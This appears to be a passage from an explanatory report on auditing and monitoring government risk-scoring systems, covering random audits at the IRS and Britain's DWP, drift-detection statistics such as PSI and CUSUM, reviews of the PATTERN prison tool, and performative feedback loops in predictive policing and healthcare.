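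All this assumes that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly find an error in just 1% of correct claims, they add about 10 false errors to the 22 real ones, and the total of 32 is enough to suggest a rise that never happened. Scaled up, the false errors number about 900. When real errors are rare, even a low rate of reviewer mistakes greatly distorts the count, so a second expert should re-decide every claim in which the audit finds an error, without seeing the first finding. The same expert should also check some of the claims that passed.

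### Checking each group

Disabled people made 17,500 of the 90,000 unflagged claims, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 194 of their claims, with four or five errors. The audit's estimate for disabled people would be no more precise than one from the sample of 200 in the table. Precision depends almost entirely on how many of a group's claims the office checks, so a small group needs nearly as many checks as a large one.

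| What the office wants to know | Unflagged claims to check |
|---|---|
| Error rate overall, with a standard error of 0.47 points | 1,000 |
| Error rate for disabled and for other claimants, each that precisely | 2,000 |
| Difference between the two groups, that precisely | 4,000 |
| Error rate for both groups in each of five age bands | 10,000 |

Measuring the difference between groups takes more checks because both groups' estimates contain chance variation. The 10,000 checks in the last line would double the office's review work, since it already flags 10,000 claims a year. An office that cannot do that many checks has to choose which groups matter most, or pool several years of audits and accept that it will detect differences later.

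The office can check fewer claims by drawing a fixed number from each group. With a plain random sample, it would need to check over 5,000 claims to reach 1,000 from disabled people. If it instead draws 1,000 from each group, it checks 2,000 in all. Each disabled person's claim then represents 17.5 claims, and each other claim represents 72.5. The office uses these numbers as weights when it estimates the total, so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

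### Random audits at the US tax authority

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random audits for many years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of IRS audit. Operational audits target returns that look wrong and usually examine particular items. Research audits cover a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn separately from groups based on income and tax credits, and examine each return almost line by line.

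The IRS uses the research audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also trains one of its main risk scores on these audits, not the operational ones. This avoids selective labels, because the training data includes all kinds of return, even those that an earlier score would not have flagged. However, it also means that many honest people go through a thorough audit. By 2022 the sample had been shrinking for some years, and the IRS was under pressure to cut it further.

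Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year later and then estimated the average amount that people had under-reported.

| Way of choosing returns | Tax recovered over the period | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Variation of the estimate between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
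|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amount, plus some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The team proposed adaptive bin sampling, which sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, favours the riskier bins and then picks returns at random within a bin. Each return keeps a known chance of selection, so the inverse-probability formula still works. The method recovered about as much tax as simply picking the riskiest returns, and its estimate was almost exactly right on average.

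But an agency makes only one estimate a year, and any single estimate from this method could easily be a third too high or too low. The typical error, combining bias and variation, is about 31% for adaptive bin sampling, 19% for picking the riskiest returns and 10% for the mixture with some random audits. The mixture has the smallest error, but Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Their position makes sense over several years, because averaging the estimates reduces random variation but not bias. A cautious agency could use a mixture to choose its cases and keep a separate random sample large enough to check the estimate.

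Random audits also helped researchers study who gets audited. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, inferred it from names and addresses. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, mainly because it audited Black claimants of a tax credit for low-paid workers more often than other claimants. They then used the random audits to test other ways of choosing returns. Choosing those with the most unreported tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that found nothing tended to. In 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's early findings supported the conclusion about audit rates, and the IRS said it would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming that credit.

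### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a model at the Department for Work and Pensions estimates the chance that each request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an official, who decides whether to pay. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists one machine learning model in use at the department and four more in development and testing.

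DWP has a partial answer to selective labels. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. DWP doesn't tell them the ratings or which cases came from the model. The sample can reveal fraud that the model missed, and hiding the ratings stops officials from simply agreeing with a high score.

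The assessment describes the model as 2.9 times as effective as a random sample that combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the figure is impossible. Fraud would be as common in the high-risk half of the sample as in the requests the model selects, so the model could be at most twice as effective as the whole sample. DWP may instead mean that it drew the same percentage of each kind, which would make the sample representative and the figure possible. Even then, the ratio does not show how often the model is right. It would be 2.9 if fraud were found in 2.9% of the requests the model selects and 1% of the sample, but also if the figures were 58% and 20%.

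DWP's estimate of fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 is still imprecise, ranging from nothing to £60 million. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, attributes this to the lack of a formal programme of random checks. In the letter, DWP also said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests, although it credited its wider controls with preventing much larger losses.

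The fairness results cover April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP compared the likelihood of being referred to an official with the likelihood that a referral was "correct", meaning that the official refused the advance. A value of 1 means the group had the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
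| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model has a clear fault in how it treats people aged 55 to 65, because it referred them far more often and was right about them less often. DWP accepts that the model works less well than it should for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

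Among people who had done nothing wrong, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to face the extra check, even though referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. If officials refuse a share h of UK nationals' referrals, a non-UK national's chance of being referred and then approved is 2.27 × (1 − 0.97h) / (1 − h) times a UK national's, which is always at least 2.27.

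Neither measure covers fraud that the model let through. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because the department requires at least 70% of people in the data to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those referred had. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's concern that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

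DWP argues that the harm is small because an official makes every decision, a refused claimant can ask again, and the typical delay for an approved high-risk request is one day. Before it had the model and its other data checks, the department made every claimant attend an appointment first. DWP also has some support from the IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, which looked at classified information about the model and took no further action. The IMA said in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model.

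That assurance answers only part of the criticism, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer foreign nationals more often if it uses something else that differs between the groups. DWP's own figures show a gap, but outsiders cannot look for the cause because DWP withheld the architecture, the training data and even the number of requests the model scores from a transparency record. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* objects to this secrecy as much as to the disparities. Still, a one-day delay is a minor harm, and the evidence so far supports fixing and explaining the model more than abandoning it.

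### The test for Universal Credit reviews

A mistake in DWP's newest project would harm claimants more. In November 2026 the department disclosed that it was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check whether an existing Universal Credit claim is correct. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, warned that a review is likely to distress some people even if their payment doesn't change, because they depend on the money.

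Many people go through such reviews for nothing. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* gives these figures, from which the percentages follow:

| Year | Reviews | Claims found incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 (32%) |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 (24%) |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 (20%) |

About 736,000 reviews in the last year found nothing wrong. The percentage may have fallen because DWP reached lower-risk claims as the programme grew, or because its staff or claimants changed. The figures cannot show which, or whether the department's targeting works at all. In 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*, an MP pointed out that the reviews were finding errors in 30% of claims, the same share as random sampling. The official in charge replied that AI could raise the rate.

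That is the best argument for the new model. If it could find errors in 30% of the claims it picked, DWP would need about 626,000 reviews to find as many errors as it did in 2024–25, and nearly 300,000 fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's other assurances: staff will make all decisions, existing equality standards apply, and DWP will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. It adds that some criteria must stay secret to protect the system from abuse.

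The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, objects that claimants will not know why DWP picked them. It also says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures support this for older people and foreign nationals, but the evidence is mixed for disabled people. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis that found a disparity related to disability. In 2025, however, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred. Illness is also not the same as disability in law.

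Parliament has had little success in getting figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer, which gave no rates and said the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to an official who decides on payment, but it did not address the substance of the question.

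DWP could settle much of the argument by reviewing 2,000 claims picked by the model, 2,000 picked by its present method and 2,000 drawn at random, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims picked by the present method and 25% of those picked by the model, the difference would be about four standard errors. The 6,000 reviews would be less than 1% of the number DWP carried out in 2024–25, although it would need more to compare age groups or nationalities. Publishing the results by group would reveal very little to fraudsters about the model's criteria.

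## How to detect drift and when to raise an alarm

An audit gives an agency the error rate for one period. To detect drift, the agency has to keep comparing new figures with those from the reference version and decide each time whether the difference is large enough to act on. If the alarm limit is too tight, staff will investigate chance variation every few weeks and soon ignore the alarms, but if it is too loose, wrong decisions can continue for months.

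Some methods for detecting drift use only the incoming claims and their scores, which an agency has the same day. Others require knowing which decisions were right, so the agency can't use them until decisions have been reviewed.

### Watching inputs and scores

The simplest input checks catch faults. If the employers' earnings file does not arrive one night, the example office's software may treat thousands of claimants as having no earnings. A daily count of empty and zero fields would reveal this the next morning.

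For slower changes, the most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI), according to Solozobov. It compares how claims are spread across bands of the score at launch and now. If pᵢ is the share of claims in band i at launch and qᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A band that has not changed adds zero, and any other band adds a positive amount, so growth in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose the example office divides its scores into three bands.

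| Score band | At launch | Now | Added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Analysts conventionally treat an index above 0.1 as a warning and one above 0.2 as a significant shift. An index of 0.063 is therefore too low to count as a warning, although the high band has grown by half. If half the claims in that band score above the review threshold, the office now flags 15,000 claims a year instead of 10,000. If the high band kept growing and only the low band shrank, the high band would have to reach about 33% of all claims before the index passed 0.1, and about 38% before it passed 0.2.

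Solozobov notes that industry limits like these have no theoretical basis. The office is better off with a limit on something whose consequences it understands. Its record already includes a monthly limit on flagged claims, which this shift would breach.

The index also isn't adjusted for the number of claims. A local office with 100 claims a month and ten score bands would have an average index of about 0.09 even if nothing had changed.

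Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because they can flag changes too small to matter. In a month with 8,333 claims, a rise in the high band from 20% to 21% is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20. But the index is only 0.0007, and the office has only about 40 more claims to review that month. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a case from supply-chain models in real use where every test that analysts ran for a change in the data was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

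### Monitoring without outcomes

A harmful change may not show in the inputs. In the earlier example of concept drift, the stability index would have stayed at zero even though half as many flagged claims contained errors.

Solozobov tested this limit on 1.37 million loans that the American platform Lending Club made over 11 years. He altered the borrowers' features alone, the outcomes alone, and both together. Changes in the features raised their stability index by up to 1.84, far above any customary threshold. When he changed only the outcomes, none of his four measures moved, which was inevitable because none of them uses outcomes. His study of card payments, described in the previous section, had the same result.

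Solozobov's test on the loan data also had a more practical problem. He combined his measures into one severity score and compared each period with a fixed starting point. In the later periods, a decade of ordinary change had already pushed the score to its maximum, so it could not register the damage he added, though the separate measures still could. An agency that monitors only a combined score may end up with an alarm that is always on.

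Some methods try to estimate accuracy before the outcomes arrive. Confidence-based performance estimation assumes that the system's scores are accurate probabilities, so if flagged claims have an average score of 0.30, it estimates that 30% of them contain errors. This works while a score of 0.30 still corresponds to a 30% chance of an error. After the concept drift, the office's flagged claims would still average 0.30, so the method would still estimate 30% when only 15% of the claims contained errors. Solozobov warns that the method typically overestimates performance in these conditions. Another approach trains a second model to predict where the first one errs, but the second model also learned from old outcomes and can become outdated in the same way.

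Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which no detector was best across all types and speeds of drift, out of more than 2,700 combinations of detector, data and settings. Choosing a better detector therefore does not solve the problem. An agency has reason to run several low-effort checks on inputs, mainly to find faults and changes in workload, and to put most of its effort into getting outcomes sooner, for example through the random audits described in the previous section.

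### Adding up small shortfalls

Suppose the share of flagged claims that contain errors falls from 30% to 24% at the example office. The office completes about 192 reviews a week, so it should find about 58 claims with errors a week before the fall and about 46 after. Chance typically moves the weekly count by about six in either direction, so one low count proves little, but several in a row are strong evidence that the share has fallen.

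The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly shortfalls. If xₜ is the number of errors that reviewers find in week t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 52 − xₜ)

The number 52 is halfway between 58 and 46. While the share stays at 30%, the office usually finds more than 52 errors, and the total stays at or near zero. After the share falls, the total grows by about six a week. The office raises an alarm when the total reaches 20.

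| Week | Errors found | Share of reviews | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the fall | 55 | 28.6% | 0 |
| 2, after the fall | 47 | 24.5% | 5 |
| 3 | 46 | 24.0% | 11 |
| 4 | 48 | 25.0% | 15 |
| 5 | 45 | 23.4% | 22 (alarm) |

None of these weeks is more than two standard deviations below the usual 58, so a manager who judged each week separately might not have reacted.

A standard approximation suggests that this rule raises the alarm about four weeks after the fall, on average. If nothing changes, the office can expect a false alarm about once in 30 years, provided that one week's results do not influence the next. Lowering the limit from 20 to 15 would bring the alarm less than a week sooner, but would cause a false alarm about every seven years. Smaller changes take longer to detect, so if the share slipped only to 28%, the alarm would take about a year on average.

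The office's record already includes a simpler rule, which starts an investigation when the monthly share falls below 26%. That rule would take a little over five weeks to detect the fall to 24% and would raise a false alarm about once every 14 years. CUSUM would detect the fall sooner and raise fewer false alarms, but the gain is modest, and an office without a statistician could reasonably keep the monthly limit. The office should also run a second CUSUM to detect increases, which can be a sign of tired reviewers.

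Detection is slower for small groups. The office reviews about 48 flagged claims a week from disabled people, and 24% of those contained errors at launch. If that share fell to 18%, a CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms would take around 12 weeks to detect the drop.

These delays start when the office gets the review results. If a review takes six weeks, the alarm for the whole caseload comes about ten weeks after the change. By then the office has flagged about 1,920 claims, and about 115 more people with correct claims face a review than would have at the old rate.

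The order in which results arrive can also mislead the office. Reviewers may close a correct claim in days but spend weeks on one with an error. The earliest results would then contain too few errors and could set off a false alarm. To avoid this, the office should group claims by the week it flagged them and wait to count each week's results until nearly all its reviews are complete.

CUSUM can also track fairness. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied it to the gap between groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. The rule adds up any excess over 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. If the gap rose to 0.15 and stayed there, the alarm would come at the third check. In Narla's test, the rule distinguished models that had never met the customary 0.1 limit on the gap from models that met it at launch and later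 slipped. Narla simulated the slippage rather than observing it in a working system.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A manager might prefer to run an ordinary significance test every Monday. At the 5% level, each test has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each test uses only the latest week's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

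If the manager instead tests all the data since launch every week, the tests overlap, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three in the first year. That chance keeps growing as long as she keeps testing, because the 5% level applies to a single test fixed in advance and she runs 52 a year. Testing more measures produces more false alarms. An office that tests six measures for each of five groups every week should expect about three a fortnight.

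Sequential tests avoid this problem because they remain valid however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet against the claim that the share is still 30%. The office starts with a stake of 1. Each time a reviewer finds an error, it multiplies the stake by 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. Each time a claim turns out to be correct, it multiplies the stake by 0.76/0.70 ≈ 1.086. If the share really is still 30%, the bet is fair:

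0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 1.086 ≈ 1

The stake therefore neither grows nor shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in a fair bet ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. The office can therefore check the stake after every review and raise an alarm when it reaches that level, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the share has fallen to 24%, the stake tends to grow and reaches that level after about 340 reviews, or just under two weeks.

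Statisticians call a running stake like this an e-process. Solozobov presents such methods as promising for monitoring AI systems but does not test them.

The simple version is slow to detect drift that starts late. After a year of reviews at the old rate, the office has lost nearly all its stake, and it would need about another year of winning bets to recover. It can avoid this by starting a new test each quarter. Each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the office should expect no more than one in five years. CUSUM handles late drift by never letting the running total fall below zero. But it lacks the lifetime guarantee, so a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, though this may take decades.

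### Replaying decisions

An agency can detect some changes sooner if it can query the system as well as watch it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulates a program that decides how much to trade based on trading costs and other inputs. For 300 periods, the program trades slightly less when costs are high. After that, it reacts to costs six times as strongly.

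One study compared two monitors. The passive monitor uses only the costs and the decisions, and measures how closely the two moved together over the last 20 periods. The replay monitor also reruns each decision with a different cost while keeping every other input the same, so any difference between the original decision and the rerun must come from the cost. The passive monitor takes longer because it has to average out the effects of the other inputs.

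Over 30 runs with the main example's settings, the replay monitor raised an alarm an average of 5.5 periods after the change and the passive monitor after 16.3, so replay was about three times as fast. The main example was a single run that overstated replay's advantage, with alarms after 7 and 55 periods. The replay monitor also detected the change in all 810 trials across a wider range of settings. Every trial had one abrupt change, so the results do not show how well either monitor would detect gradual drift.

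Replay helps a benefits agency detect changes in the system itself, such as a supplier's unannounced update. The example office's 5,000 stored test claims rely on the same idea. Replay would not catch concept drift if the software stayed the same, because each claim would get the same score as before. The agency also needs the supplier's permission to run the queries, and Aldridge and Krawciw say contracts do not yet routinely grant it.

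Their other simulation shows how steady totals can hide harm to a group. After retraining, a fraud model starts to rely on a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. Staff then adjust the threshold, as is common practice, so that the model still declines 12.5% of payments. The share of honest customers' payments that the model declines rises from 11% to 25% in the affected group and falls from 11% to 5% among everyone else. Alarms on the overall decline rate and on fraud losses never go off in the 200 batches after the change.

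A measure of how far the wrong decisions lay from the threshold raised an alarm after 13 batches. Calculating it requires knowing which payments were fraudulent, so in practice the alarm would be delayed by weeks while customers disputed them. The measure also missed 17% of weaker changes. A table of wrongly declined payments by group would show the harm directly, but only if someone had thought to include the affected group.

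This simulation also gives some evidence on where to set the alarm limit. With the limit at three standard deviations from normal, the monitor took 18 batches on average to detect a change. At four it took 35, and at five it missed 20% of changes. Even at three, false alarms occurred in fewer than 1% of the periods tested. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the higher limit of four for trading, where a missed change costs money, and three for fraud, where it may mean unlawful discrimination. An agency that decides on benefits is closer to the fraud case.

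All these detection times come from simulations or calculations. Solozobov and Narla added artificial changes to real data, while Aldridge and Krawciw used artificial data as well. None of them tested a detector on harmful drift in a working system. The supply-chain tests did involve systems in use, but they provide evidence only about useless alarms. Rao and colleagues say that the best monitoring frequency is still an open question.

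### Scheduled reviews of a federal prison tool

Governments more often rely on scheduled re-validation. Some of the most detailed reviews cover PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release or other benefits for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those who stay in the two lower risk categories earn another five days, so an inflated score can keep someone in prison longer. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results.

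The reviews test whether the score predicts reoffending, whether prisoners can lower it while in custody, and whether it works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. The fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The AUC, the measure of ranking described earlier, was between .745 and .776 for scores at the last assessment before release. This is close to the .75 to .79 in the Institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). In the lowest risk category, 9.6% of men were arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years, compared with 77.5% in the highest.

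An agency that watched only these figures would miss the tool's racial disparities. Among men with the same score for general reoffending, the rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for Black men than for white men, so the tool overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's. That gap had grown since the previous review, while the gap for Hispanic men had shrunk from about 6 points to 4.3. The tool understated the relative risk of Native American men, whose rate was 12.5 points higher than that of white men with the same score.

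Among men who did not reoffend within three years, the general score placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the two higher risk categories. The separate scale for violent reoffending, however, understated Black men's risk by about 5 points. Applying the same correction to every Black prisoner's score on both scales would therefore make one of them less accurate.

The reviews led to changes. According to the National Institute of Justice, officials removed two items that they believed worsened racial disparities before the tool came into use in January 2020. A year later, the first review found discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified some items. Reviewers found these by examining the data and code behind the tool, which an alarm based on the tool's results would not have examined. The Bureau corrected the typing errors in its forms, and researchers rebuilt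 the tool from corrected data. The new version took effect in April 2022, about 15 months after the Institute published the discrepancies.

The rebuilt tool neither caused nor fixed the racial differences in prediction. At the same time, the attorney general changed the cut-off points between risk categories, which the National Institute of Justice says reduced the tool's racial impact. But moving a cut-off changes who counts as low-risk without changing what a given score means for each group. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconvictions instead of arrests. This might reduce some of the differences, but in 2024 nobody knew when the data would be ready.

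The greatest weakness of the reviews is their delay. The people in the 2024 review had all left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the reviewers had to calculate their scores from old records. After four reviews, the Institute had still not tested the tool on people whose time in prison it had affected.

Much of this delay comes from waiting three years to see who reoffends, and the Institute's results suggest that a shorter wait would be enough. For men, the AUC for general reoffending was .750 after one year and .775 after three, and the group differences were similar at both points. The Bureau could therefore check each month's releases a year later, with an alarm for every group large enough to measure, and keep the full review for problems that require reading the code. It would also need to act on what the reviews find. The 2023 review reported that the Bureau counted prisoners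 on a waiting list for classes as enrolled, although the developers had not, and the 2024 review reported the same discrepancy.

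## When decisions change the data used to judge them

A decision system affects its own caseload, but methods for detecting drift mostly assume that the caseload changes for outside reasons, such as a factory closure or a new form. Suppose the example office starts to phone flagged claimants before it pays them, and many correct their mistakes during the call. The share of flagged claims with errors falls, and a CUSUM raises an alarm, even though the score is as good as before and the calls are working.

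Performativity is the effect of a prediction or decision on the outcomes later used to judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

### Stable models and best models

Ordinary training assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an organisation uses a model with settings θ. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

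PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical public loan fund with two equally large groups of borrowers. If scores had no effect, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. But the fund sets interest rates by score, so each percentage point that a group's score is above 50% raises its true default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

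| Model | Prediction for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining leads to the stable model, whose predictions are correct. The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has a lower average error, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A public fund presumably doesn't want to drive risky borrowers into default just to make outcomes easier to predict. Taking a model's effects into account therefore helps only if the loss function measures something the agency cares about.

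Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change to the model changes the data only slightly. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. They also gave conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

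A more basic question for a government is often whether the system does any good. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model. An agency can retrain until its model is stable and still not know whether claimants would be better off without it.

### Outcomes, records and behaviour

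*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and described several kinds of feedback loop. Three of these matter most for a government agency.

A decision can prevent the outcome the model predicted, as when a hospital arranges extra care for a patient who seems likely to be readmitted, or cause it, as with the bank's interest rate. In the example office, a phone call may prevent an error, while a suspended payment may cause one by forcing a claimant to move out of her home, which makes the address on her claim wrong.

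A decision can also affect what the agency records without changing the outcome itself. If the office trains its next score on its review results, selective labels create a feedback loop, because the old score determined which cases the office reviewed and therefore which errors could appear in the new training data.

Finally, people can change their behaviour in response to the system. Claimants who hear that irregular earnings lead to a review may start to report a monthly average. The score then detects fewer of their errors, though they make as many as before. Other claimants may respond by checking their forms more carefully, so not all such changes are evasive.

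An agency needs to know how its decisions are changing the data because the remedy depends on it. Statistical weighting can correct for records the agency failed to collect, but it cannot show what would have happened to someone if the agency had treated them differently. Neither weighting nor retraining stops people from adapting to the next version of the system.

### Patrols and crime records

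Predictive policing is the standard example of decisions changing the data used to judge them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one patrol a day to one of two districts. The chance that a district gets the patrol equals its share of recorded crime, and the force adds any crimes the patrol finds to the records. The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its true share of crime.

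Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime and a patrol finds one crime per visit, but the old records show 60 crimes in one district and 40 in the other. Over the next 100 days, the first district gets about 60 patrols, which find 60 crimes, and the second gets 40 patrols, which find 40. The records now show 120 and 80. The first district still has 60% of recorded crime, so the new data seem to confirm the old and do not move the share towards the true 50%.

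If crime rates differ between districts, the records get worse over time. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, with 3.69 incidents a day in one and 2.82 in the other. At those rates, the first district should get 56.7% of patrols. But allocating patrols by police records, which show 609 past incidents in the first district and 379 in the second, would give it 61.6%. The table shows what happens next on average if each patrol finds all of that day's incidents in its district.

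| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 609 | 379 | 61.6% |
| Patrols, days 1–100 | 62 | 38 | 61.6% |
| Crimes found, days 1–100 | 227 | 108 | 67.8% |
| Records after 100 days | 836 | 487 | 63.2% |
| Crimes found, days 101–200 | 233 | 104 | 69.2% |
| Records after 200 days | 1,070 | 591 | 64.4% |

The first district's higher crime rate counts twice, because each patrol finds more crime there and more patrols go there. Its share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so its total share keeps rising. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, in which 1% of records dropped out each day, the model eventually sent every patrol to the first district. If the force kept all its records, the district's share would reach only about 70% after 1,000 days. Discarding old data, a common way to keep a model current, speeds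 up the feedback loop because each new record counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues also proved that even if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. But this can be slow. Ignoring chance, a force that starts with 100 records in each district and sends out one patrol a day would need more than 300 years to send 60% of its patrols to the second district. With 100 patrols a day, it would need less than four years.

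The correction divides the crimes found in each district by the chance that a patrol went there. For the first 100 days in Oakland, that gives 227 / 0.616 ≈ 369 and 108 / 0.384 ≈ 282, so the first district's share is 369 / 651 = 56.7%, which is correct. The example office uses the same inverse-probability weighting in its random audit. Ensign and colleagues applied it by randomly discarding records, more often in the district where a patrol was more likely, so a police force could use the method without changing its supplier's software. They tested it on the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product, over simulated years. The patrol shares varied widely between runs without the correction and stayed near the right value with it. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it.

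As in the audit, every district must have some chance of selection. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop people more readily in one district, the weighted records will still overstate crime there. This evidence all comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows how a loop can arise but not how large it is in any real police force.

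### Retraining on outcomes that the system prevented

Successful decisions cause a different problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that makes emergency hospital admission more likely. A risk score reflects this, so doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

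The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the chance of the outcome Y for a patient with features X. The new score estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the chance of Y when doctors have seen ρ₀ and acted on it. Once the new score replaces ρ₀, doctors no longer get the warnings that kept the risk down.

The same could happen at the example office. Suppose it phones everyone whose score is above 20%, and the calls cut the share of these claims with errors from 30% to 10%. After the office retrains the score on these results, the same claims score 10%, so the calls stop and the share with errors returns to 30%. The next retraining raises the score to 30%, and the calls start again. This cycle continues for as long as the office keeps retraining the score, even though the claimants don't change.

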